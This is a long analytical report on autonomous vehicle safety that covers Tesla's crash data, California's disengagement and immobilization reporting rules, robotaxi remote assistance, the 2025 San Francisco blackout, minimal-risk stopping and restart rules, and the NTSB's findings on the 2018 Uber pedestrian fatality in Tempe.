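Tesla has far more data on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which it says has about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. That figure measures a person and a computer driving together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 out of 100. The car then crashes once in a million miles, but without the driver it would crash 100 times as often. A low crash rate under supervision could therefore come from good software or from good supervision. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and may avoid it where driving is hardest.

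The figure is disputed even as a measure of supervised driving. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a commentator critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes in the first nine months of 2026 in which airbags deployed and Tesla's driver assistance was engaged. Such crashes rose 160% in a year on highways and 186% elsewhere, while active subscriptions rose only about 67%, which suggests a higher crash rate. But the counts also include Tesla's older Autopilot system, and each subscriber may be driving more miles. The share of miles driven off highways also rose, from 36% to 42%, and city streets have more crashes per mile.

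Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, writes that Tesla reported 236 crashes involving its driver-assistance system for July 2026, its highest monthly total, up from 135 in March. Four of the crashes killed a total of seven people. In one, a Tesla turning left in Maryland failed to yield to an oncoming motorcycle, killing both people on it and a passenger in the car. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe further cases. Tesla confirmed that the system was engaged in all four fatal July crashes, but it redacted the description, the software version and whether the system was designed for that type of road. The reports therefore don't show whether the software made the error, whether the driver had time to correct it, or whether the software or the driver had changed the car's course in the last 30 seconds.

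NHTSA opened investigations of the supervised system in October 2024, over crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, and in October 2025, over traffic violations such as running red lights. These investigations can determine whether the system has a defect, but not how often a Tesla driving alone crashes. Calculating that rate would require Tesla to publish its unsupervised miles by city and unredacted crash reports.

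## What disengagement and remote-help records show

A crash rate leaves out how often a car needed human help to avoid a crash or to get moving again. Since 2014, California has required companies to report some of this for cars they are testing. For taxis in service, the public has had to rely mostly on what the companies choose to disclose.

### California's disengagement reports

Until this year's rule change, companies that tested automated driving systems in California had to report every time a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, test cars drove more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*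 compiled the figures for three companies:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog is a campaign group that was fighting a ballot measure by Uber, Nuro's partner, but its arithmetic is correct.

By this measure, Zoox's cars are three times as good as Waymo's and 94 times as good as Nuro's. Chance explains only part of the gap. With 20 disengagements, Zoox's long-run figure could be from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles. Differences in driving conditions are a bigger problem. A car that tests on wide, quiet streets will need less help than one that tests downtown, and the DMV warns that the reports aren't designed for comparing companies.

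The reports also leave out commercial service. Waymo's test cars drove 3.3 million miles in California in a year, while its driverless fleet was covering more than 4 million miles a week nationwide by February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo presumably uses test drivers mainly for driving its cars aren't yet ready to do alone, so its disengagement rate may reflect its hardest miles.

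Tesla is missing from California's disengagement records. Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026) found that the company had logged no autonomous test miles in the state for six years in a row. According to The Robot Report, companies don't have to report on systems below Level 3, so the state's records could omit every takeover by the drivers who supervise Tesla's Bay Area taxis.

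Companies also differ in what they count. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" for this reason. Even the California DMV has described the requirement in two ways. Its February release refers to takeovers prompted by a failure or concern, whereas its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules refers to any deactivation, including routine ones.

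Worse, a company's miles per disengagement improve if its drivers wait longer to take over. Suppose two companies use identical software, and each company's cars meet 100 doubtful situations in 100,000 miles. The software would handle 99 and crash in one. The first company's drivers take over every time, so they have no crashes and score 1,000 miles per disengagement. The second company's drivers wait until a crash looks likely, so they take over only ten times, once too late to prevent a crash. They score 10,000 miles per disengagement, ten times better than the first company despite the crash.

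Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors backed, both called disengagement reports misleading, even though their own results were among the best. Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019 and Cruise averaged 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020).

The reports are more useful for following one company over time than for comparing companies, because routes and instructions to drivers usually vary less from year to year than from company to company. Waymo's average distance between disengagements rose from 5,600 miles in 2017 to about 11,000 in 2018, when its test cars drove 1.26 million miles, according to Automotive Fleet. That increase probably reflects real progress. The average has since risen more slowly, to 19,234 miles, but Waymo moved much of its easier driving into driverless service during that time, so the slower rise doesn't show that progress stalled.

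Nuro's average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. It had more than twice as many disengagements in fewer miles, a change far too large to be chance. The software may have got worse, but a new vehicle, harder routes or more cautious drivers could have had the same effect. A regulator would have good reason to ask Nuro what changed.

### What California requires now

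The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026 and dropped disengagement reports, which it said had not provided "meaningful safety insights". Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies with testing permits must instead report every month:

- each time a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably, even if a simulation suggests that nothing would have happened
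- each "immobilization", in which a driverless car stopped in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely
- each time the car braked at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and lost at least 3 meters per second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more
- the number of miles driven in autonomous mode.

These duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect. In February, the DMV said it also planned to require commercial services, where most driverless cars operate, to report immobilizations and mileage.

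Each time a car is immobilized, the company must report how long it stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether it was on railway tracks. It must also report whether other cars from its fleet were stuck within 50 meters at the same time. That entry would identify events like the one in North Beach in 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped together.

The rules also require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). When officials close off an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* gives July 1, 2026 as the start date for the emergency provisions.

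Immobilizations are a better measure than disengagements because they record trouble for other road users, and a company can't improve its figures by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over. But companies still decide whether a takeover was a response to a malfunction. The definition of an immobilization also excludes a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives off on a remote agent's advice, because nobody has retrieved it or driven it. None of the new monthly reports include the number of requests for remote help.

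### How remote help works

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. His office published the replies in one file. It opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from a driverless trucking company, and includes letters from Waymo and Tesla.

A Waymo car sends a request to a remote agent when it meets something ambiguous, even if it could confidently proceed without an answer. The agent may have to check whether the car is clean or empty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the suggested path or wait before following it. In one example from Waymo's letter, a car waited because a cyclist was about to ride into the path. After handling a request, the agent returns to a pool and waits for one from another car, so nobody watches any one car continuously.

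Remote staff need to understand the scene quickly. Zoox's letter describes a tool that shows them the car's planned actions and lets them see and hear what its sensors pick up. Tesla's connection carries video, sound and data about the car's condition.

Tesla's operators also wait for a request from the car or a passenger. They can change the car's path or destination, restart its systems, or nudge it a short distance forward or back. As a last resort, they can drive it. According to Tesla's letter, they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10.

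Waymo doesn't use remote driving. It has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had used this only in training. When remote advice isn't enough, Waymo usually has to send someone to the car. A Tesla operator may be able to move a stuck car sooner, but has to steer using delayed video and can't feel the car move. The trainee remote drivers in Las Vegas found this difficult.

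The companies have disclosed the following:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff on duty | About 70 worldwide, for 3,000 cars | Not disclosed |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| One-way connection delay | 150 milliseconds (US), 250 (abroad) | Not disclosed |
| Average time to get an answer | "A matter of seconds" | Not disclosed |
| Requests per mile | Withheld | Withheld |

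Waymo's figures date from February 2026, and its fleet has since grown to about 4,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimated in October that Tesla had 1,000 robotaxis.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars get remote help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo argues that the number of requests isn't important because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a reasonable objection to publishing only that number, but Waymo could also publish how many of the agents' answers its cars used.

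The staffing figure is a poor guide to how much help the cars need. Waymo's cars together drive 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could give up to 8,400 answers an hour, or about one for every three miles. The true rate could be close to that or hundreds of times lower.

Markey's office focuses largely on connection delays, which averaged between about 100 and 300 milliseconds at the companies that gave figures. These delays matter for remote driving but much less for remote advice, because the person giving it takes several seconds to answer anyway and the car keeps monitoring the road.

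Wrong advice seems more dangerous. Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The car's ability to reject bad advice didn't prevent the mistake. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

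### Tesla crashes under remote control

Federal crash reports confirm that Tesla's remote operators sometimes drive its taxis. In May 2026, a Model Y in Houston needed help to leave a residential dead end. It ended up on a grassy slope, and the operator trying to free it hit a tree stump at 2 miles an hour. Nobody was hurt, according to 金融界's *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告，首次向美监管机构确认远程操作员* (2026).

That article was AI-generated, but other reports support its main points. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, gives the same report number and confirms that Tesla formally classed the crash as involving a remote operator. *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026) also describes the tree stump.

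This was the first of Tesla's 22 reports on its automated system to list the operator as remote. In earlier reports, Tesla had left the entry blank or listed someone in the car. But crash descriptions that Tesla released in May showed that two earlier collisions had happened under remote control, so anyone relying on that entry would have missed them. By November, Motorhead had counted five cases in which a remote operator had intervened.

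Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort in "rare cases" but hasn't said how often it happens, so these reports don't give a failure rate.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that they could go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its service was smaller. With so many signals out, the requests piled up and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

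Waymo's account, published three days later, acknowledges that the delays added to congestion. A summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more serious effects revealed at a city hearing on March 2, 2026. People had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of them. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff also struggled to get timely responses from Waymo, and once waited almost an hour.

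SFCTA also states that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, but this figure may include repeated stops by the same cars. It would be half of Waymo's national fleet at the time, and a later Bloomberg estimate put the company's San Francisco fleet at more than 1,200.

The two accounts are compatible. There were 63 retrievals for 7,000 dark signals, or about one for every 111, so the cars could have handled 99% of the signals and still caused these problems. Neither account mentions a collision.

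Before Waymo explained what happened, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected all the advice they got, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting requests. Waymo's account points to a shortage of agents, perhaps made worse by poor sorting. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive can then waste time, because a blocked car can't use its answer until the one in front has moved.

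In December, Waymo said it was updating the software across its fleet to give cars information about power outages, so that they would cross intersections with unlit traffic lights more decisively. In March, the company told the hearing that it had adjusted the driving system, given its emergency hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars it had per remote agent or when it would be able to respond faster.

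The update addresses the right problem, but only Waymo's own statements support it so far. A good test would be to compare requests per dark signal in the next large outage with December's figure.

### Why a low average doesn't prevent a backlog

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 1,000 taxis share ten agents, and each request takes an agent one minute. On an ordinary day, each car requests help once every 200 minutes, so five requests arrive each minute and the agents are busy half the time.

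Then the power fails. Each car now reaches a dark signal every five minutes and asks for confirmation at one in ten, or once every 50 minutes. Even without the usual requests, 20 now arrive each minute and the agents can clear only ten:

growth of the backlog = 20 − 10 = 10 cars a minute

After ten minutes, about 90 cars are waiting. The growth then slows, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. With W cars waiting, (1,000 − W) / 50 requests arrive each minute. The backlog stops growing when W reaches 500, because ten requests then arrive each minute and ten are answered. Half the fleet is then standing still and each car waits about 50 minutes for an answer, even though the cars cross nine out of ten dark signals without help.

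A six-hour blackout would barely change the yearly average, adding at most 5,400 requests, or 0.2%, to the roughly 2.6 million the fleet normally makes in a year. If the cars asked for help independently of one another, a minute with 20 or more requests would happen only about once in five years. In a blackout it happens minute after minute, because all the cars have the same problem.

Doubling the number of agents from ten to 20 would only just let the company keep up with requests. If it instead changed the software so that cars requested help at one in 25 dark signals, eight requests would arrive each minute, and the original ten agents could handle them. Waymo's update could therefore help more than a large increase in staff.

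A third option is to take cars off the road before the queue gets long. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. This works best while the cars can still reach a place to park.

The harm also depends on where the cars wait. In the December blackout, the same backlog would have caused much less harm if the cars had pulled over where there was room before waiting for an answer.

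## Engineering analyses of stopping safely and setting off again

A car that can't continue its trip may have only seconds to find somewhere to stop. ISO 23793, the international standard for minimal risk maneuvers, covers three kinds of stop. In a straight stop the car only brakes, in an in-lane stop it also steers to follow its lane, and in a shoulder stop it pulls out of the traffic. A fourth option is "limping", or driving on slowly to a better place. Options further down the table usually leave the car somewhere safer, but more of the car has to be working:

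| Option | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes, and enough power to apply them | The car leaves its lane on a bend, or someone hits it from behind |
| In-lane stop | Also steering, and a computer that can find the lane | The car blocks the lane |
| Shoulder stop | Also sensors facing sideways and backwards, and software that can plan a lane change | Another vehicle is in the way, or there is no shoulder |
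| Limping | All of these, for several minutes | A second fault on the way |

A driverless car therefore needs a second way to brake and steer, a separate power supply and a backup computer. A backup is less useful if it is identical to the main unit, because the same fault, such as a software bug, can disable both. Suppose each unit fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one trip in a million. If 5% of failures had a shared cause, both would fail on about one trip in 20,000. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, recommend backups of different designs where appropriate, and point to the nuclear industry's use of different diesel generators for emergency power.

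*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) shows how a car might choose its response to a fault. The car has a main computing channel and a separate safety channel. If the safety channel develops a fault, the main one drives the car to the nearest repair shop. If the car has to rely on the safety channel and its sensors, it pulls over gently. If the main channel then fails completely, the safety channel first cuts the power to the main computer, because a faulty computer might send any command, then pulls the car over quickly or, if necessary, stops it in the lane. The designers assume that the car is in a safe state as soon as this last mode begins, so their proof doesn't cover what the traffic behind might do.

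Even a car that can reach the shoulder and stop there has to decide when to brake. Under the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving, manufacturers should aim for braking of no more than 4 meters per second squared, except after a severe failure. At that rate, a car going 29 meters a second (65 miles an hour) needs 7 seconds and 105 meters to stop. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) simulates a faulty car in a line of automated vehicles, braking either at once or only after it has left the lane. If leaving the lane takes four seconds, a car that brakes at once will slow to 13 meters a second while it is still in front of the others. A car that waits won't hold anyone up, but it will travel 116 meters at full speed with a fault and then need another 105 meters of clear shoulder to stop.

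### When the least risk is still too much

The Waymo that stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 had no shoulder to use. Stopping in the lane may have been the least risky choice still open to it, but two other vehicles crashed while getting past. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work by Gyllenhammar and colleagues, who judge a stopped state by three things: how often cars end up in it, how dangerous the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

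crashes per year = stops per year × chance of a crash per minute × minutes until the car moves

Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 stops a year in freeway lanes, each minute stopped carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a crash, and the cars set off again after ten minutes. That gives ten crashes a year. If the cars stopped on the shoulder instead, at a tenth of the risk per minute, but waited 100 minutes for a tow truck, there would still be ten crashes a year.

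The wording of international rules has begun to reflect this problem. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks the drafting, lists a proposed change to one table from "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is more accurate because it doesn't imply that no better option existed.

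### Kröger and Brettin's analysis

Wolfgang Kröger is a nuclear safety specialist at ETH Zurich, and Leon Brettin works on remotely operated vehicles at the Technical University of Braunschweig. Their analysis, from August 2026, starts where most research on minimal risk maneuvers ends, with the car already at a standstill. They list 27 reasons why a car might have stopped:

- **Driving failures within the ODD (17 reasons).** These include crashes, hardware and software faults, loss of power, a lost radio connection, sudden ice, fog banks and objects on the road.
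- **Reaching the limits of the ODD (4).** For example, the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, or its sensors no longer give reliable information.
- **Events the designers didn't expect or consider (6).** These range from temporary official restrictions to passengers who misbehave and combinations of events that nobody imagined.

The groups overlap. Poor lane markings are in the first group and incorrect ones in the second, and passengers who interfere with the car appear in both the first and the third. The overlap matters because Kröger and Brettin's advice depends partly on the group. Their remote operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or have it limp elsewhere.

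| Where the car has stopped | After a fault in the car | At an ODD limit, or after something unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane | Check whether it can limp to the shoulder | Check immediately whether the trip can continue |
| Freeway shoulder | Compare staying with rejoining traffic or limping to an exit | Stay, or rejoin if the cause has gone and merging is safe enough |
| City or rural lane | Move it aside unless moving adds risk | Move it aside slowly if it can do so safely |
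| Beside a city or rural road | Leave it and arrange a repair | Leave it, or rejoin once the cause has gone |

These recommendations come from reasoning about speeds and positions. Kröger and Brettin assign no numbers to the risks and warn that real values could change the order of the options.

They also drew "scenario trees" for five of the reasons, in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. Each tree starts with a cause, such as a failure of the car's power supply, and branches at a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an outcome. In most cases the car could begin its maneuver and stop safely. In some it would have kept driving in a way that broke traffic rules or went beyond its design, which raises the question of whether someone outside the car should monitor it continuously. Many branches ended with the car temporarily going back into traffic to reduce the risk,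 sometimes with a partly defective driving system. The trees can show that a troublesome outcome is possible, but they don't show how common it is because the branches have no probabilities.

### One branch: a broken sensor on a freeway shoulder

Suppose a stone damages a car's forward lidar at 65 miles an hour, and the car pulls onto the shoulder. The operator's decision might go like this:

1. **Does the lidar work again?** If it does, the car could rejoin the traffic. Accelerating at 2 meters per second squared, it needs 14.5 seconds and 210 meters of clear shoulder to reach 65 miles an hour. With only 50 meters, it would merge at about half the speed of the other traffic. Kröger and Brettin note that an operator may reasonably leave a perfectly healthy car on the shoulder for this reason.
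2. **If not, can the other sensors support slow driving to the next exit?** If the exit is a kilometer away, limping there at 5 meters a second takes a little over three minutes, while a tow truck might take 40. Limping is then the better choice unless a minute of it is more than 12 times as dangerous as a minute of standing still.
3. **Could the car stop safely again on the way?** If the shoulder disappears at a bridge, a second fault would leave the car in a traffic lane, so it should probably stay put.

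The factor of 12 is a wide margin, but limping has its own dangers. Kröger and Brettin warn that the connection to the operator could fail partway, that a faulty car could swerve into the next lane, and that other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving.

Sometimes a stopped car can neither stay nor move without unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car shouldn't drive in places where a stop would leave it in that position, even if it can drive there well. This would rule out many tunnels and bridges, but engineers would make the decision at the design stage, when they have time to think about it.

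### What the rules require before a restart

The EU regulation allows a stopped car to set off again only after its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. It leaves most of the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed requirements for returning to traffic in the European, German, Swiss or American rules they examined, or in the main safety standards. They also found nothing on partial failures, such as the loss of backup power in a car that still drives normally.

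They studied the 2022 text, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March. That text sets conditions for approving the car, whereas the national rules cover the operator's duties in more detail. The German details come from the ordinance on autonomous vehicles, as reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, and the Swiss ones from Kröger and Brettin.

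| | EU | Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the car sets off | Self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone | The supervisor investigates why the car stopped and whether it had to, and records the result | The operator checks the maneuver the car proposes |
| Choosing the way out | Left to the operating manual | The supervisor approves the car's proposal, or suggests another if the car requests one | The operator accepts a proposal or picks from several |
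| If the car can't drive itself away | A person may drive it at up to 6 km/h | After a defect, the supervisor takes over the driving until the car is repaired | Only a driver on the spot may move it |

The German Road Traffic Act, as worded in the Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/29875*, makes the supervisor responsible for assessing an alternative maneuver and clearing the car to perform it. The supervisor needs an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, plus training from the manufacturer. Assistants need three years' experience in the field and yearly training that ends with a test on simulated breakdowns.

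The EU's speed limit of 6 kilometers an hour would change the decision about the broken lidar. The last kilometer would take ten minutes, so driving on is worthwhile only if each minute of it is less than four times as dangerous as a minute spent stopped. The person driving must also be in the car or within 10 meters of it, which on a freeway could mean walking along the shoulder. The limit doesn't apply to "dual mode" cars, which people can also drive at normal speeds.

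In Germany, if a stopped car endangers traffic, someone must remove it from the road at once, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the recorded data. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's association, calls for a workable interpretation of this duty, in line with the rules for ordinary cars. This is fair if "at once" would mean faster recovery than for a broken-down human-driven car. But a fleet can have many cars stuck at the same time, which rarely happens with private cars.

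### Remote operation where the car can still stop by itself

Remote help can leave a car without a backup. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe a driverless car that reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain (ODD). A remote operator guides it through, but the connection fails halfway. The automated driving system (ADS) would then have to stop the car safely in a place it wasn't designed for.

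Engineers usually respond by trying to make the connection more reliable, but the car's manufacturer doesn't control the mobile network. Brettin and colleagues instead propose allowing remote operation only in conditions where something on board can still bring the car to an adequate stop without the connection. In their example, the ADS can drive on a highway in dry weather. In rain, a remote operator has to drive, but the car can still stop safely by itself. Nothing on board can cope with snow, so a regulator might permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter.

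Some of the same researchers had simulated a car simply braking when the connection drops on a city street, with a human driver following, and judged it unsafe. If both cars are traveling at 13 meters a second and brake equally hard, but the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap must be at least 19.5 meters to avoid a collision. City drivers often follow more closely than that.

The proposal is a sound principle, though nobody has tested it on a road. Its main drawback is cost. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that a system able to stop safely without anyone's help is itself a Level 4 system, which many companies hoped remote driving would let them avoid building. Co-author Ole Hans works for the remote-driving company Vay. The proposal would restrict where such a company could operate, but spare it from having to prove that its connection almost never fails.

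A low speed limit may achieve some of the same benefit more easily. Tesla caps its remote driving at 10 miles an hour, and a car braking at 4 meters per second squared stops from that speed in 2.5 meters. The proposal matters most at higher speeds, where remote driving would be more useful.

### Blocked ambulances and orders from the police

A car may also have to move because someone with authority needs the space. A June 2026 review of stopping incidents by Tandon and colleagues includes accounts from a 2024 California Assembly hearing. In one, a driverless car blocked emergency vehicles and kept police from reaching a mass shooting. Other cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires, and one drove away from police officers who had stopped it. After the 2026 mass shooting in Austin, responders had to steer a driverless car out of an ambulance's way by hand.

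Some of these cars stopped when they should have moved, while others kept going when they should have stopped. A better default response wouldn't fix both problems, and this is the review's strongest argument for cars that understand and obey police and emergency crews. Tandon and colleagues cite software that recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide, during which a car at 13 meters a second travels about 8 meters. The tests used a fixed set of gestures in controlled conditions, so accuracy could be lower with smoke, darkness or an improvised wave.

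The car must also judge who is giving the order, because otherwise anyone in a reflective vest could direct it. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the car estimate both what a gesture means and whether the person has authority, then pass its uncertainty to the planner. California's new rule avoids some of this difficulty by having officials send the order to the company, which then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. That may be too long for an ambulance crew facing a stopped car.

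The review can't give rates for any of this, and Tandon and colleagues add that companies and public bodies report such incidents inconsistently.

### Human approval or automatic recovery

Engineers disagree about whether a person should approve every restart. ISO 23793 always requires human interaction before a car resumes operation, while the EU regulation allows it to resume after self-checks alone. Kröger and Brettin want cars eventually to recover without outside help, but consider human assistance essential while the technology is new.

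The argument for requiring human approval before a car sets off again is strongest when the cause of the stop is unknown. A self-check covers problems that the designers thought of, so the car may pass it after an event they never considered. Moving can also be more dangerous than staying put, as when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over in San Francisco in 2023 with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

But human approval isn't an independent check if the person sees the scene mainly through the car's own sensors, one of which may have caused the stop. Kröger and Brettin also expect errors from operators who have little to do and then suddenly face a complicated problem. Approval also takes time. For example, Waymo's cars waited for answers during San Francisco's 2025 blackout.

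The cause of the stop seems the best basis for deciding whether a car may set off again without a person's approval. A car that stopped for a fog bank or a blocked road can detect when the fog or blockage has cleared, and making it wait for a person adds risk for little benefit. After a crash, a hardware fault or a stop whose cause the car can't identify, a person should decide. If the car is in immediate danger where it stands, Germany's approach of clearing the road before investigating makes sense, provided someone checks beforehand that nobody is under or against the car.

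Companies could test automatic recovery without the risk of letting the car carry it out. Before a human answers, the car would record what it would have done by itself, and reviewers would later judge whether that was safe. If none of the decisions in 3,000 independent stops were unsafe, then by the rule of three, the rate of unsafe decisions for stops of the same kind would be below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

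## Two crash investigations, Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

After a serious crash, investigators can work out what the car's sensors detected, how its software responded and what the people responsible for it were doing, often to a fraction of a second. Crash counts don't include this detail. Two crashes have unusually full public records. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking across the road. In San Francisco, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her along the street while pulling over.

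### Tempe, March 18, 2018

At 9:58 p.m., Uber's experimental automated driving system was driving a Volvo SUV along a road with a 45 mph speed limit, with a test driver behind the wheel. The victim, whom KPBS (2019) names as Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median, away from any crosswalk. The table follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

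| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Software's forecast of her path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the same two forecasts |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
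| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, when the car was still about 350 feet away. The software forecast her path from her past positions and a goal typical of whatever it had classified her as, such as following the lane for a vehicle. But each time the classification changed, it discarded her past positions and forecast that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history of positions, it forecast that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it never forecast that she would be in the car's path.

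The positions in the report imply that the pedestrian was walking at about 1.6 meters a second and had about 7 meters to go before she reached the car's lane. Extending a straight line through her positions from the first second would have placed her in that lane about a second before the car arrived.

The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers, since its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its training for test drivers covered them.

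### A delay, disabled brakes and a distracted driver

With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but it held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called "action suppression", because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Hard braking couldn't prevent it, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and started to slow down gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

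Hard braking could still have made the impact less severe. The car was traveling at 19.3 meters a second and had about 22 meters left. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 meters per second squared, at which the car needed 19.3² / (2 × 7), or 26.6 meters, to stop. But braking that hard from the start would have reduced the impact speed to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 meters a second, or 18 miles an hour

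Removing the delay alone would not have achieved this. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so reaching full force would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. With that limit, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles an hour. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the braking build up four times as fast. By the same calculation, the two changes together would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 miles an hour.

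The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

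Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the real car was going slightly faster than 43 miles an hour, the highest speed at which its pedestrian braking was meant to work. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy at the correct speed, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. This makes the disabled pedestrian braking one of the best-supported causes in the investigation.

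The test driver was the last safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Her last long glance down lasted from six seconds to one second before the impact. The NTSB tested visibility at the site and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Her inattention was a serious breach of the rules, but research on vigilance gives little reason to expect anyone to watch a mostly reliable system closely for hours.

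### Uber's safety culture and the changes it made

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

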